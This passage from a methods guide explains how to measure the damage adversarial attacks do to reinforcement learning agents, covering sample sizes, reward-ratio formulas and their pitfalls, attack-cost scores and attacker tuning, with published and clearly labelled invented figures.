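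The method also needs a large record of natural episodes. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000, although 300 were enough to control false alarms for the cheetah once they had averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps. Natural episodes are usually easy to collect because they need no attacker. The fixed episode length is harder to ensure, because attacks often end episodes early by making a robot fall or a car crash, and the tester would have to decide how to score the missing steps.

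### Choosing the number of episodes

A formula gives a first estimate for tests of the mean. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop Δ at the 5% level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (σ_N² + σ_A²) / Δ²

episodes of each kind, where σ_N and σ_A are the standard deviations of the natural and attacked returns. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², for the 5% level and the 80% power. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies the equal-spread version to training runs. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from seed to seed, a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, a gain of 3 takes 44 and a gain of 2 takes 99. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs.

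For the invented data, with a drop of 14.4 and standard deviations of 5.0 and 21.3, the formula gives about 19 episodes of each kind, which is enough to show that the drop is above zero. If the tester requires the whole interval to lie above 10 points, Δ is only the remaining 4.4 points, and the formula gives about 194 episodes of each kind.

The standard deviations have to come from a pilot study, and small pilots tend to underestimate them. *How Many Random Seeds?* calculates that five runs give a standard deviation about 6% too low on average, and that an error of 40% is not unusual. In one of its examples, such an error cuts the recommended sample from 17 to 7. The paper advises at least 20 pilot runs and a final sample larger than the formula suggests. Rare collapses make the problem worse because a small pilot can miss them. If the attack ruins one episode in five, a pilot of ten attacked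 episodes has an 11% chance of containing no ruined ones. In the invented data, the eight intact attacked returns have a standard deviation of only 5.8. Using that figure, the formula would recommend 3 episodes instead of 19.

Simulation avoids the formula's assumptions and works for any test:

1. Run a pilot on seeds that the final test will not use, with several hundred natural episodes if they are cheap.
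2. Decide the smallest damage that would matter and build a set of attacked returns that shows it, for example by replacing 10% of the natural returns with the score of a ruined episode.
3. Draw n returns at random from each set, apply the chosen test and record whether it rejects.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The share of rejections is the power, accurate to about 1 percentage point.
5. Draw both samples from the natural set and repeat. The share of rejections is now the false-positive rate, which should be 5% or less.
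6. Increase n until the power reaches the target, usually 80%.

The code can be checked against known results. Welch's test should have about 86% power with 20 episodes of each kind when returns are normal and their means are one standard deviation apart. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test should have about 38% power with 50 episodes of each kind when the attack ruins one in five of the episodes it targets.

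If the false-positive rate in step 5 is wrong, the same simulation can supply a better threshold. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of a learning algorithm's prediction errors, did this for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It compared 8,192 errors, rescaled to a standard size, with two theoretical curves. For each curve, it generated 10,000 artificial samples, rescaled them in the same way and used their D values to set the cutoff.

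The simulation has to copy the whole procedure, including any plan to stop early. A tester who checks the results at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a false-positive rate of about 19%. Greenberg and Mannor simulate complete sequences of natural episodes, record the lowest p-value in each sequence, and set the threshold for every check at the level that only 5% of these lowest values fall below.

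## Dividing attacked reward by natural reward

A test can show that an attack lowered a victim's return, but the loss is measured in one task's reward units. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned the training data of a simulated walking robot and a simulated car, the robot's mean return fell by 2,694 points and the car's by 130. These drops do not show which agent was harmed more, because the robot would have scored 3,132 points without the attack and the car only 191. To compare such results, researchers divide the loss by a reference score, and the choice of reference can change the conclusion.

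### Five published formulas

In the formulas below, N is the mean natural return, A is the mean attacked return and m is the lowest possible score in the game.

Qu and colleagues introduced the reward ratio, A/N, in 2020 under the name "relative robustness". Earlier studies had usually compared agents by their reward under attack, which favours agents that earn more reward without an attack. Qu and colleagues proposed the ratio as a supplement to the attacked reward.

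*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* reports the percentage of reward lost, (N − A)/N. Zhou and colleagues call the same formula the "attack effectiveness rate", where N is the reward of an agent trained on clean data and A is the reward of one trained on poisoned data. Korkmaz divides the loss by N − m, the victim's largest possible loss, to compare results across games and learning algorithms.

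The newest formula comes from *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks agents that learn to predict how their environment will respond and use those predictions to choose actions. It automatically searches for damaging attack settings and measures the lost reward as (N − A)/(abs(N) + 1), where abs(N) is N without its sign. The added 1 prevents division by zero when N, the natural return, is zero.

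The last column of the table applies each formula to the invented data, where N is 100.5 and A is 86.1.

| Name | Formula | Used by | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ratio ("relative robustness") | A / N | Qu and colleagues | 85.7% |
| Percentage reduction | (N − A) / N | *Gray-box Adversarial Attack* | 14.3% |
| Attack effectiveness rate | (N − A) / N | Zhou and colleagues | 14.3% |
| Normalised impact | (N − A) / (N − m) | Korkmaz | 0.143 if m = 0 |
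| Normalised reward drop | (N − A) / (abs(N) + 1) | Guo and colleagues | 0.142 |

The reward ratio and the percentage reduction always add up to 100%, so they contain the same information. When returns are far above zero and the lowest possible score is zero, all five formulas give practically the same answer. Their answers differ when scores are negative or close to zero.

### What the division offers

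Dividing attacked return by natural return makes victims with different starting scores comparable. Zhou and colleagues trained the walking robot with several learning algorithms. Under attack, the agent trained with CQL fell from 3,132 points to 438, and the agent trained with BC fell from 744 to 107. The CQL agent lost about four times as many points, but both lost 86% of their return.

Dividing by natural reward also puts tasks on the same scale, so their results can be averaged. The same attack removed 87% of the average return on the walking robot, 89% on a hopping robot, 86% on a running robot and 68% on the car, for a mean of 83%. An average of the raw points would mostly reflect the running robot, whose agents scored 4,456 on clean data, compared with 283 for the car's agents.

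The choice between the ratio and the reduction affects how large a difference looks. When Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker access to only 1% of the data, the reward reduction for the CQL walker fell from 86% to 70%. The agent kept 952 points instead of 438, so its reward ratio more than doubled, from 14% to 30%.

Dividing one reduction by another obscures this further. According to the paper's introduction, the attacker with 1% access achieves 86% of the full attacker's effect. That figure fits the results for changes of up to 25% in the data, where the two attackers' reductions are 77% and 90%. For changes of up to 5%, the limit in most of the experiments, the same calculation gives 81%.

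### Negative scores

Two of the Pong agents that Qu and colleagues compared illustrate how negative scores can make the reward ratio misleading. Without an attacker, the agent with ordinary training averaged 21.0 and the one trained against attacks averaged 10.1. Under attack, both fell to −21, the lowest possible score. Their reward ratios are −100% and −207.9%, so the second agent looks twice as fragile even though it lost fewer points. The table adds two invented agents that also fall to −21.

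| Natural return | Drop | Reward ratio | Normalised impact | Guo and colleagues' drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.0 | 42.0 | −100% | 1 | 1.91 |
| 10.1 | 31.1 | −207.9% | 1 | 2.80 |
| 1.0 (invented) | 22.0 | −2,100% | 1 | 11.0 |
| −5.0 (invented) | 16.0 | 420% | 1 | 2.67 |

All four agents lose every point under attack, but their ratios range from −2,100% to 420%. The last agent has the highest "robustness" because its natural and attacked rewards are both negative, which makes the ratio positive.

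The ratio fails here because a mean return of zero has no special meaning in Pong, where it only shows that the agent and its opponent won the same number of points on average. If the game added 21 points to every final score, the agents would play exactly the same, but the two published agents would have natural returns of 42 and 31.1 and attacked returns of 0, so both ratios would be 0%. Normalised impact is 1 before and after the change, because the extra 21 points cancel in both N − A and N − m.

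The same problem can arise when every reward is positive. Designers of simulated robots often add a fixed bonus for each step on which the robot stays upright. Suppose an attack cuts the return from 500 to 100 over 1,000 steps without making the robot fall, so the ratio is 20%. Adding a bonus of 1 point per step raises the returns to 1,500 and 1,100, and the ratio to 73%.

Normalised impact can understate the damage when the lowest possible score is far below anything an attack is likely to produce. In the Atari game Boxing, scores run from −100 to 100, and an agent that presses buttons at random scores about 0. Under attack, the ordinary agent in Qu and colleagues' comparison fell from 70.9 to 4.8, little better than random play. The reduction is 93%, but the normalised impact is only 66.1/170.9 = 0.39. An impact close to 1 would require an attack that drives the score close to −100, far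 worse than random play.

### Weak agents with high ratios

On the Atari game Road Runner, Qu and colleagues' defended agent, A2PD, has a higher reward ratio (relative robustness) than its strongest rival, a defended version of SA-DQN, although the rival scored 12,656 points more under attack. A2PD scored 29,252 without an attacker and 32,076 with one, a ratio of 109.7%. The rival scored 44,638 and 44,732, a ratio of 100.2%.

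Neither agent lost any reward under attack, so the ratios are not evidence that one resists attacks better than the other. Qu and colleagues attribute their agent's lower attacked score to its lower natural score, and they designed the ratio for this situation. But the defence itself may have lowered the natural score. On Road Runner, the A2PD student scored less than the teacher it had learned to copy, and dividing the student's attacked return by its own natural return leaves out this loss.

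Dividing by a fixed reference score shows that loss. The agent with ordinary training scored 45,534 without an attacker. Under attack, A2PD keeps 70% of that score and the SA-DQN agent keeps 98%. This comparison is approximate because the ordinary agent's score comes from another paper. Someone choosing an agent to use under attack would still prefer the one with the higher attacked return, whatever its ratio.

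### Dividing by values near zero

The trading study illustrates what happens when natural rewards are small. For each of its three victims in three market configurations, it lists the mean reward per step with and without the adversary trading alongside. The last two columns below are calculated from those means.

| Trader | Market | Natural | Attacked | Drop | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
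| Baseline | 1 | 0.541 | −0.484 | 1.025 | 189% |
| Baseline | 2 | 0.318 | −1.093 | 1.411 | 444% |
| Baseline | 3 | 0.332 | −1.146 | 1.478 | 445% |
| Ensemble | 1 | 0.727 | −0.051 | 0.778 | 107% |
| Ensemble | 2 | 0.611 | −0.823 | 1.434 | 235% |
| Ensemble | 3 | 0.698 | −0.983 | 1.681 | 241% |
| Industrial | 1 | 0.598 | −0.291 | 0.889 | 149% |
| Industrial | 2 | 0.919 | −1.094 | 2.013 | 219% |
| Industrial | 3 | 0.859 | −0.432 | 1.291 | 150% |

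The trading study reports an overall reduction of 214.17%. It averages the nine natural rewards (0.623) and the nine attacked rewards (−0.711), then divides the difference by the first average. Averaging the nine percentages instead, so that all cases count equally, gives 242%. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives more weight to cases with larger natural rewards. The two baseline cases with natural rewards near 0.32 therefore raise the second average, which would be 184% without them.

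The same loss gives a larger percentage reduction when the natural reward is smaller. A drop of 1.4 is a 100% reduction when the natural reward is 1.4, 1,400% when it is 0.1 and 14,000% when it is 0.01. Dividing by a small number also magnifies measurement error. If the baseline trader's true natural reward in the second market were 0.25 instead of 0.318, its reduction would be 537% instead of 444%.

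The percentages also rank the victims differently from the raw drops. Averaged over the three markets, the drop is 1.30 for the baseline trader, 1.30 for the ensemble and 1.40 for the industrial trader. Dividing these by the average natural rewards gives reductions of 329%, 191% and 176%, so the industrial trader lost the most reward but has the smallest percentage. The study confirms a common reward scale only for the baseline trader and the ensemble, whose percentages are far apart even though they lost almost the same amount.

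#### Profit per episode and per step

The study also measures the victims' lost profit in two ways. The first averages the percentage reduction in each episode's profit over 50 episodes. The second calculates the percentage reduction at each step and averages it across steps. The abstract gives the per-step figures.

| Trader | Mean reduction per episode | Mean reduction per step |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 139% |
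| Ensemble | 74% | 94% |
| Industrial | 67% | 86% |

A reduction of 139% would normally mean that the trader ended with a loss, while a reduction of 88% would mean that it kept some profit. Three invented trading steps show how the two figures can differ.

| Step | Natural profit | Attacked profit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 500% |
| 3 | −2 | −4 | −100% |
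| Total | 8.1 | 1.6 | 80% |

The mean of the three step reductions is 147%, although the trader lost 80% of its total profit. The second step dominates the mean because its natural profit is close to zero. The third step's reduction has the wrong sign because dividing by a negative profit turns a larger loss into an apparent improvement. A trader often gains or loses very little in one step, so per-step percentages are especially prone to both errors.

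There may also be a selection effect, since the study's text describes the reported figure as the best per-step result from the 50 episodes, while the heading of the results table describes an average. The profit and reward results do not fit together well either. The baseline trader's reward is the change in its portfolio's value, so a negative mean reward should mean that it lost money overall, which would be a profit reduction of more than 100%. The reported per-episode profit reduction is 88%. The study does not explain the difference or list the profits a reader would need to work it out.

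Reversing the two numbers in a division causes a different mistake. The study reports that the adversary consumed 427.77% less budget than the baseline victim, but a positive amount cannot shrink by more than 100%. The adversary lost 16.66% of its portfolio and the victim lost 87.94% of its returns, so the victim's percentage is 428% larger than the adversary's, but the adversary's is only 81% smaller than the victim's.

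### Adding 1 to the denominator

Guo and colleagues' formula removes two of these problems. Its denominator is never zero, and it ignores the sign of the natural return, so a drop in return always gives a positive value. For the invented Pong agent whose return falls from −5 to −21, the plain percentage reduction is −320%, while the new formula gives 2.67.

The result can still be very large when the natural return is small. Guo and colleagues attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, on 26 Atari games. The mean drop was 1.034, compared with 0.497 for an existing search method that they adapted. A drop above 1 means that the victim lost more than its whole reward, which happened in only two games, Pong (1.971) and Private Eye (7.146). The median drop was 0.81, and leaving out Private Eye alone lowers the mean to 0.79.

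Without these two games, the mean drop is 0.74 for WMAttack and 0.35 for the adapted method, so WMAttack still does about twice as much damage. It also did more damage on 24 of the 26 games than either method Guo and colleagues compared it with.

The measure can be unstable, as results from Private Eye show. The game subtracts points for some mistakes, and under this formula any drop above 1 requires a negative attacked return. Guo and colleagues do not list the returns, but if the natural return were 100, a drop of 7.146 would mean an attacked return of −622. Another kind of attack on the same game produced a drop of −3.286, which, with the same natural return, would mean the victim's return rose to 432.

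Those swings matter for conclusions based on the mean. WMAttack uses a language model to propose attack settings, and Guo and colleagues compared six such models. The best model produced a mean drop of 1.034 and the next best 0.916. Over 26 games, that difference adds up to about 3.1, and a single Private Eye result could easily account for it. The program's overall score for an attack, which combines the drop with other terms such as running time, has the same problem, since Private Eye contributes 5.98 of WMAttack's 11.19 points across all games.

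The added 1 also makes the result depend on the units of reward. If the trading rewards are in dollars, the formula gives 1.411/(0.318 + 1) = 1.07 for the baseline trader in the second market. In cents, the same rewards give 141.1/(31.8 + 1) = 4.30. The reward ratio, the percentage reduction and normalised impact do not change with the units. Training set-ups often rescale rewards, so two laboratories that log the same agent's rewards on different scales would report different drops.

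The 1 makes almost no difference when returns are in the hundreds or thousands. Guo and colleagues also tested 20 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns run from 0 to 1,000. The mean drop was 0.682, and no task's drop exceeded 0.993. These figures are close to ordinary percentage reductions.

### A confidence interval for a ratio

A ratio of two means is uncertain in both its numerator and denominator. The simplest way to compute an interval for it is to use the same bootstrap as for the return drop, but divide the resampled attacked mean by the resampled natural mean instead of subtracting. On the invented data, the ratio is 85.7%, with a bootstrap interval from about 72% to 97%.

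The other common method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, turns the ratio into a difference. If the true ratio is r, then A − rN should be zero apart from chance. Its standard error is √(SE_A² + r²SE_N²), where SE_A and SE_N are the standard errors of the two means. The interval contains every value of r that satisfies

(A − rN)² ≤ t² × (SE_A² + r²SE_N²)

where t is the same multiplier as in Welch's interval. Solving for r gives the two ends:

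r = [AN ± t × √(A²SE_N² + N²SE_A² − t²SE_A²SE_N²)] / (N² − t²SE_N²)

For the invented data, with t = 2.23, the interval runs from 71% to 101%. It includes 100%, just as Welch's interval for the drop included zero. At r = 1, the condition above is Welch's test, so the two methods always agree on whether the attack had a significant effect.

When natural and attacked episodes share seeds, the tester has to keep the pairs together. The bootstrap then resamples whole pairs, and Fieller's method subtracts 2r times the covariance of the two means from the expression in brackets. For the five Pong pairs, whose ratio is also 85.7%, the paired interval is 74% to 92%. Ignoring the pairing widens it to between 54% and 130%.

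#### When the interval has no ends

If the natural mean is less than t standard errors from zero, the denominator N² − t²SE_N² is negative, and Fieller's method does not give a bounded interval. Consider a weak Pong agent that averages 1 point without an attacker and −3 with one, over 50 episodes in each condition with a standard deviation of 5 (invented figures). The drop is 4 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 6, so the attack clearly worked. The ratio is −300%, but Fieller's method allows every ratio below −102% and every ratio above 754%, because the true natural mean could plausibly be positive or negative.

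The bootstrap hides this problem. In about 8% of the resamples, the natural mean is below zero and the ratio changes sign. Sorting the ratios and cutting off the ends still gives two finite endpoints, but they have no useful meaning. A simple precaution is to check how many standard errors the natural mean is from zero.

#### Ratios above 100%

If an attack has no effect, about half of all measured ratios will be above 100% by chance, so a ratio above 100% does not by itself show that the attack helped the victim. Qu and colleagues report 30 attacked means for their agent, from six attacks on each of five games, and 19 are higher than the natural mean.

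If the published spreads are standard deviations over 50 episodes, Fieller's interval for A2PD's ratio of 109.7% on Road Runner runs from 99.9% to 120.3%, so the data are consistent with an attack that had no effect. On Boxing, the ratio is 110.4% and the interval, from 100.2% to 121.9%, only just excludes 100%. This is weak evidence of a real benefit, because Boxing is one of the more extreme results among several games and the ratios for all six attacks on it are divided by the same natural mean.

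The reversed ranking on Road Runner is also within the noise. The two ratios differ by 9.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.2 points if the SA-DQN agent's figures also come from 50 episodes. By contrast, the two attacked returns differ by about eight standard errors. Narrowing the interval for A2PD's ratio to ±5 points would take about 200 natural and 200 attacked episodes.

A maximum score limits how far the ratio can rise. An agent that already scores 21 in Pong, the maximum, cannot exceed 100%, while a weaker agent could do so by luck. The spacecraft agent that Mohan and colleagues found did better under attack was also weak.

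Normalised impact needs an interval as well. For an optimised attack on the game James Bond, Korkmaz reports a score of 285 with a standard error of 25, and an impact of 0.451 with a standard error of 0.231. The other results for the game suggest that the natural score was about 519. The error in the attacked score therefore adds only about 25/519, or 0.05, to the standard error of the impact, so most of the uncertainty must come from elsewhere, probably the natural runs. With a standard error of 0.231, the true impact could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

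### Choosing a formula

The right formula depends on what the tester knows about the lowest score.

| Situation | Measure to report |
|---|---|
| Rewards cannot be negative, and the natural mean is far above zero | Reward ratio or percentage reduction |
| Rewards can be negative, and the game has a known minimum | Normalised impact, with the minimum stated |
| Rewards can be negative, and no minimum is known | Return drop, or the drop divided by the gap to a random agent's score |
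| The natural mean is close to every available reference score | Return drop only |

In the first row, "far above zero" can be measured in standard errors. If the natural mean is 20 standard errors above zero, uncertainty in the denominator alone adds about 10% either way to the ratio. At 5 standard errors it adds about 40%, and the ratio is hardly worth reporting. A fixed bonus for staying upright should be subtracted from both returns before dividing.

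For the second row, the tester should also run a random agent. If it scores well above the minimum, as in Boxing, the tester can report a second figure with the random agent's score in place of m. In Pong the two figures are almost the same, because a random agent loses nearly every point.

When no minimum is known, the random agent's score can stand in for it. The tester measures this score on the same task and game version, with its own episodes and standard error. An attack can push the victim below the random agent, so a result slightly above 1 is informative. If the victim barely beats the random agent, it has little skill to lose and this denominator is also close to zero. Any percentage would then mostly reflect noise, so the tester should report only the return drop and its interval.

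Dividing the drop in reward by the standard deviation of the natural returns works only if those returns vary from game to game. The ordinary Pong agent in Qu and colleagues' comparison scored 21.0 with a standard deviation of 0.0, so any drop would come out infinitely large.

To summarise several tasks, the tester can list the result for each one and report the median, which one extreme result, such as Private Eye's, cannot move far. Pooling the raw returns before dividing, as the trading study did, makes sense only when every task uses the same unit of reward. The tester should choose the average before the runs, for the same reason they should choose the test beforehand.

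Whatever the formula, the tester should report both raw means, with their spreads and the number of episodes, so that readers can recalculate the result with another formula and catch mistakes. On Pong, Qu and colleagues list a ratio of 100% for A2PD, but their means of 20.7 and 21.0 give 101.4%. Korkmaz's scores and impacts for the game Time Pilot imply a natural score of about 9,440 for six of the seven attacks. The seventh, rotating the image, left a score of 3,150, which should give an impact of 0.67, but the printed value is 0.581, so either the score or the printed impact is probably wrong.

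Raw mean rewards also show how to interpret a drop of zero. Every attack that Guo and colleagues tried on the game Freeway produced a drop of 0.000, even though the attacks changed many of the agent's actions. The agent may have withstood the attacks and kept a high score, or it may have scored nothing even without them and so had no reward to lose.

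## Counting the attacker's budget and effort

None of the formulas for lost reward accounts for how much an attack changes, what access it needs or how long it takes to prepare. Suppose two attacks each take 12 points from the Pong agent. One alters every frame, needs a copy of the victim's network and took a week to tune, while the other alters ten frames and needs only the screen images. The second attack is the more serious threat, so to compare attacks fairly, the tester also has to record what each one required.

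### Return against perturbation size

A comparison at a single value of ε can mislead. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested the learned attacker Robust SARSA on three defended versions of the one-legged robot Hopper, at three budgets. The paper introduces the defence Advis.

| Defence | Return at ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 1,366 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
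| Radial | 1,004 | 859 | 820 |
| Advis | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 |

Advis leads SA-Reg by 640 points at the smallest budget and by 37 at the largest, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors.

The area under the curve of return against ε summarizes an agent's returns at several attack budgets in one number. Mohan and colleagues divide it by the same area for the unattacked agent, so a value of 1 means that the attack caused no loss. They measure returns at ε = 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. If straight lines join the points, the area is a weighted average of the five returns, with weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. The spacing of the ε values sets these weights, so adding or dropping a value changes the score.

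| Agent | ε = 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0.73 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 0.73 |

Agent B is the better choice if no attacker can exceed 0.025, but a very bad one if an attacker can reach 0.05. The tester should therefore publish the curve along with the area under it.

### The RoAd-RL benchmark

RoAd-RL, a benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, has two environments. In LunarLander the agent lands a spacecraft using eight measurements, and in highway-v0 it drives in traffic using 25. They trained six agents, one for each pairing of an environment with an algorithm (DQN, PPO or SAC). Combining these agents with four attack settings and eight defence settings gave 192 configurations. They ran each configuration for 120 episodes at each ε, or 115,200 episodes in all.

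The four attack settings were no attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and JSMA. PGD takes ten smaller steps where FGSM takes one, and JSMA changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration. The table gives the normalised areas without a defence.

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Spacecraft, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
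| Spacecraft, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Driving, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Driving, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Driving, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

The most damaging attack differs between agents. PGD did the most damage to the spacecraft's SAC agent, but the simpler FGSM did more damage to the DQN agent. Both attacks are designed to disturb the network's output at each step, and a larger disturbance does not necessarily reduce reward more.

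The same ε also limits different quantities in different rows. For agents that choose from a list of actions, such as DQN, it limits the change to each input separately. For agents with continuous controls, such as SAC, it limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared input changes. Moving all eight spacecraft inputs by 0.05 gives a change of length 0.14, nearly three times the length allowed against the SAC agent. The SAC agent's 0.590 therefore came from a smaller perturbation than the DQN agent's 0.848.

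Some defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones took the spacecraft's DQN agent from 0.793 to −2.018 under FGSM. Temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, raised the spacecraft's SAC agent from 0.590 to 0.752 under PGD. But it cut the driving SAC agent from 1.002 to 0.541 under FGSM, which had done no damage alone. This contradicts the abstract's description of smoothing as consistently strong. The results table gives no spreads and omits one of the eight defence settings. Without spreads, small differences could be noise, such as smoothing's gain from 0.793 to 0.805 for the spacecraft's DQN agent under FGSM.

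### The fewest steps that ruin an episode

*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) measures how many steps an attacker needs. The victim agents played CartPole, pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earning 1 point per step, up to 500.

The adversary is another reinforcement learning agent. At each step it either leaves the victim alone or forces it to take the action that the victim's own network rates lowest. Each forced action costs the adversary 1 point, and at the end of the episode it receives 500 minus the victim's return. It therefore learns to maximise

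(500 − victim's return) − number of forced actions

In a second experiment, the adversary paid a heavier penalty for every forced action beyond a cap of five.

| Victim | Steps attacked, no cap | Return drop, no cap | Return drop, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488 | 224 |

Without a cap on the attacker's steps, the three victim agents look equally fragile and a reward ratio would not separate them, but when the attacker is limited to five steps, the DQN agent loses twice as much reward as the A2C agent.

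Seven perturbed steps are 1.4% of a full episode, but a victim that loses 491 points survives only about nine steps, so the adversary attacked nearly 80% of the steps played. A tester should report both the count and the share of steps played. The short episodes also explain why the adversaries mostly struck early. Behzadan and Hsu read the early timing as evidence against the view of Lin and colleagues that late perturbations do the most damage, but an episode that ends after nine steps has no later steps to perturb.

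The method assumes that the attacker can force any action, so it ignores the budget ε, and an attacker with a small budget might need more steps. Because the adversary is trained, the step count can also be too high. Seven forced steps are enough to ruin the DQN agent's episode, but a better adversary might need fewer.

### Scores that combine damage and cost

Behzadan and Hsu chose to penalize the adversary 1 point per forced action. At 100 points per action, the penalty for the seven-step attack would exceed the 491 points it removes. Any score that combines damage and effort includes such a weight, which can determine which attack ranks first.

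Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score an attack as

α(s − a) + (1 − α)(U − A)/(U − m)

Here s is the share of attacked steps at which the victim's action changed, a is the share of all steps attacked, A is the attacked return, and U and m are the highest and lowest possible scores. The first bracket is larger when attacks are rare and reliably change the victim's action, and the second term is larger when the victim loses more points. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 and illustrate the score with three Pong attacks. The table adds a fourth, invented attack and a second value of α.

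| Pong attack | Attacked return | Steps attacked | Actions changed | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.38 | 56% | 100% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −8.69 | 15% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −11.44 | 4% | 98% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 4 (invented) | −21 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Of the three published attacks, Attack 3 does the most damage and perturbs the fewest steps, so it beats the other two at any α. The invented attack, which perturbs every frame and makes the victim lose every point, ranks last at α = 0.5 and first at any α below about 0.2. At α = 0.5, it also scores the same as an attack that changes a single action in a game the victim still wins 21–0.

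Li and colleagues also trained their own attacker to maximise this score, then used the score to compare that attacker with others that had not been trained on it. In Pong, with PGD perturbations, their attacker scored 0.98, compared with 0.87 for attacking only when the victim strongly preferred one action and 0.81 for attacking at uniform intervals. Part of that lead may come from training on the score.

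Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, multiply damage by a penalty for each attack. Their victims are simulated cars, and the attacker tries to cause a crash. The score is

collision rate × exp(−ω × average number of attacks)

with ω = 0.05, so each extra attack lowers the score by about 5%. In their main comparison the attacker could perturb at most four steps of an episode of up to 30. Three of the four attackers learned with help from an "expert", a network trained to imitate earlier successful attacks. These are the results against a SAC driver merging onto a main road, with the last column recalculated from the published averages.

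| Attacker | Collision rate | Attacks per episode | Score, ω = 0.05 | Score, ω = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 69.8% | 2.78 | 0.607 | 0.400 |
| Expert as a penalty in the reward | 68.2% | 2.63 | 0.598 | 0.403 |
| Expert as a constraint | 69.8% | 2.83 | 0.605 | 0.397 |
| Fan and colleagues' method | 70.3% | 2.99 | 0.605 | 0.386 |

Fan and colleagues' method has the highest collision rate and would rank first for any ω below about 0.034. The attacker without an expert would rank first between about 0.034 and 0.15, and the one with the reward penalty would rank first above that. These rankings are all uncertain, because the collision rates differ by at most 2 points and their standard deviations across five trained attackers are 2 to 4 points.

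There is no need to weight damage against effort when one attack does at least as much damage as another with no more effort. For example, the attacker without an expert beats the constrained one because it causes the same collision rate with slightly fewer attacks. Otherwise, the tester should report damage and effort side by side so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Access and training

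FGSM, PGD and JSMA need no training, but they need the victim's network to calculate how its output responds to each input. Among learned attackers, SA-RL produces the altered observation directly and learns from the victim's lost reward, so it does not need access to the network's internals. PA-AD chooses a target action for the victim, then uses the network to find the perturbation that provokes it. Behzadan and Hsu's adversary needs the victim's estimates of how good each action is. If the tester cannot read them, the paper suggests training a copy of the victim by imitation.

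Training an attacker can take more steps than training its victim. Fan and colleagues trained each attacker for 512,000 steps against drivers that had trained for 14,000. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, each SA-RL or PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, as many as the victim. These steps are easy to collect in a simulator but would be much harder to collect on a real car.

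### Tuning the attacker to the victim

A weak attacker makes any victim look robust, and learned attackers are weak when their settings are wrong. The same study tested how much the settings matter by running 432 versions of PA-AD against six defences. The versions covered every combination of six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for its value estimates, two network types, three levels of encouragement to explore and two limits on the size of each update. For each defence, the study listed the strongest 5%, about 22 versions.

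They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of versions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 versions that share four have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so a tester who tuned PA-AD on one defence and reused the settings on another would probably overstate the second defence's robustness.

Chance could explain some of the disagreement. If many versions are almost equally strong, which ones make the top 22 depends on luck in training, so two lists for the same victim would also differ. Ranking the versions twice against one victim, with new attacker seeds, would show how much of the disagreement is due to luck, but the study does not describe this check.

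For the main evaluation, the researchers trained three seeds of each PA-AD version, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers. This gave 2,328 attackers per victim, far more than earlier studies used. In total, the attackers trained for about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as the victim.

The kind of attacker can matter as much as the settings. A Walker2d agent defended with PA-ATLA had a natural return of 5,781. The strongest of the 600 SA-RL attackers reduced its return to 4,701, but Robust SARSA reduced it to 1,624. A study that used only SA-RL would have reported a loss of 19% instead of 72%.

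A search that uses less compute might find attackers that are nearly as strong. The researchers drew 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings for Robust SARSA and ran them against PA-ATLA agents. No random search beat the full grid, but larger searches came closer.

### The minimum and the CVaR over attackers

A tester who runs hundreds of attackers needs to summarize their results. Suppose, using invented figures, that agent X keeps a return of 3,000 against 95 of 100 attackers and falls to 100 against the other five, while agent Y keeps 2,500 against all 100.

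| Summary over 100 attackers | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,855 | 2,500 |
| Median | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Minimum | 100 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 100 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 2,275 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 2,710 | 2,500 |

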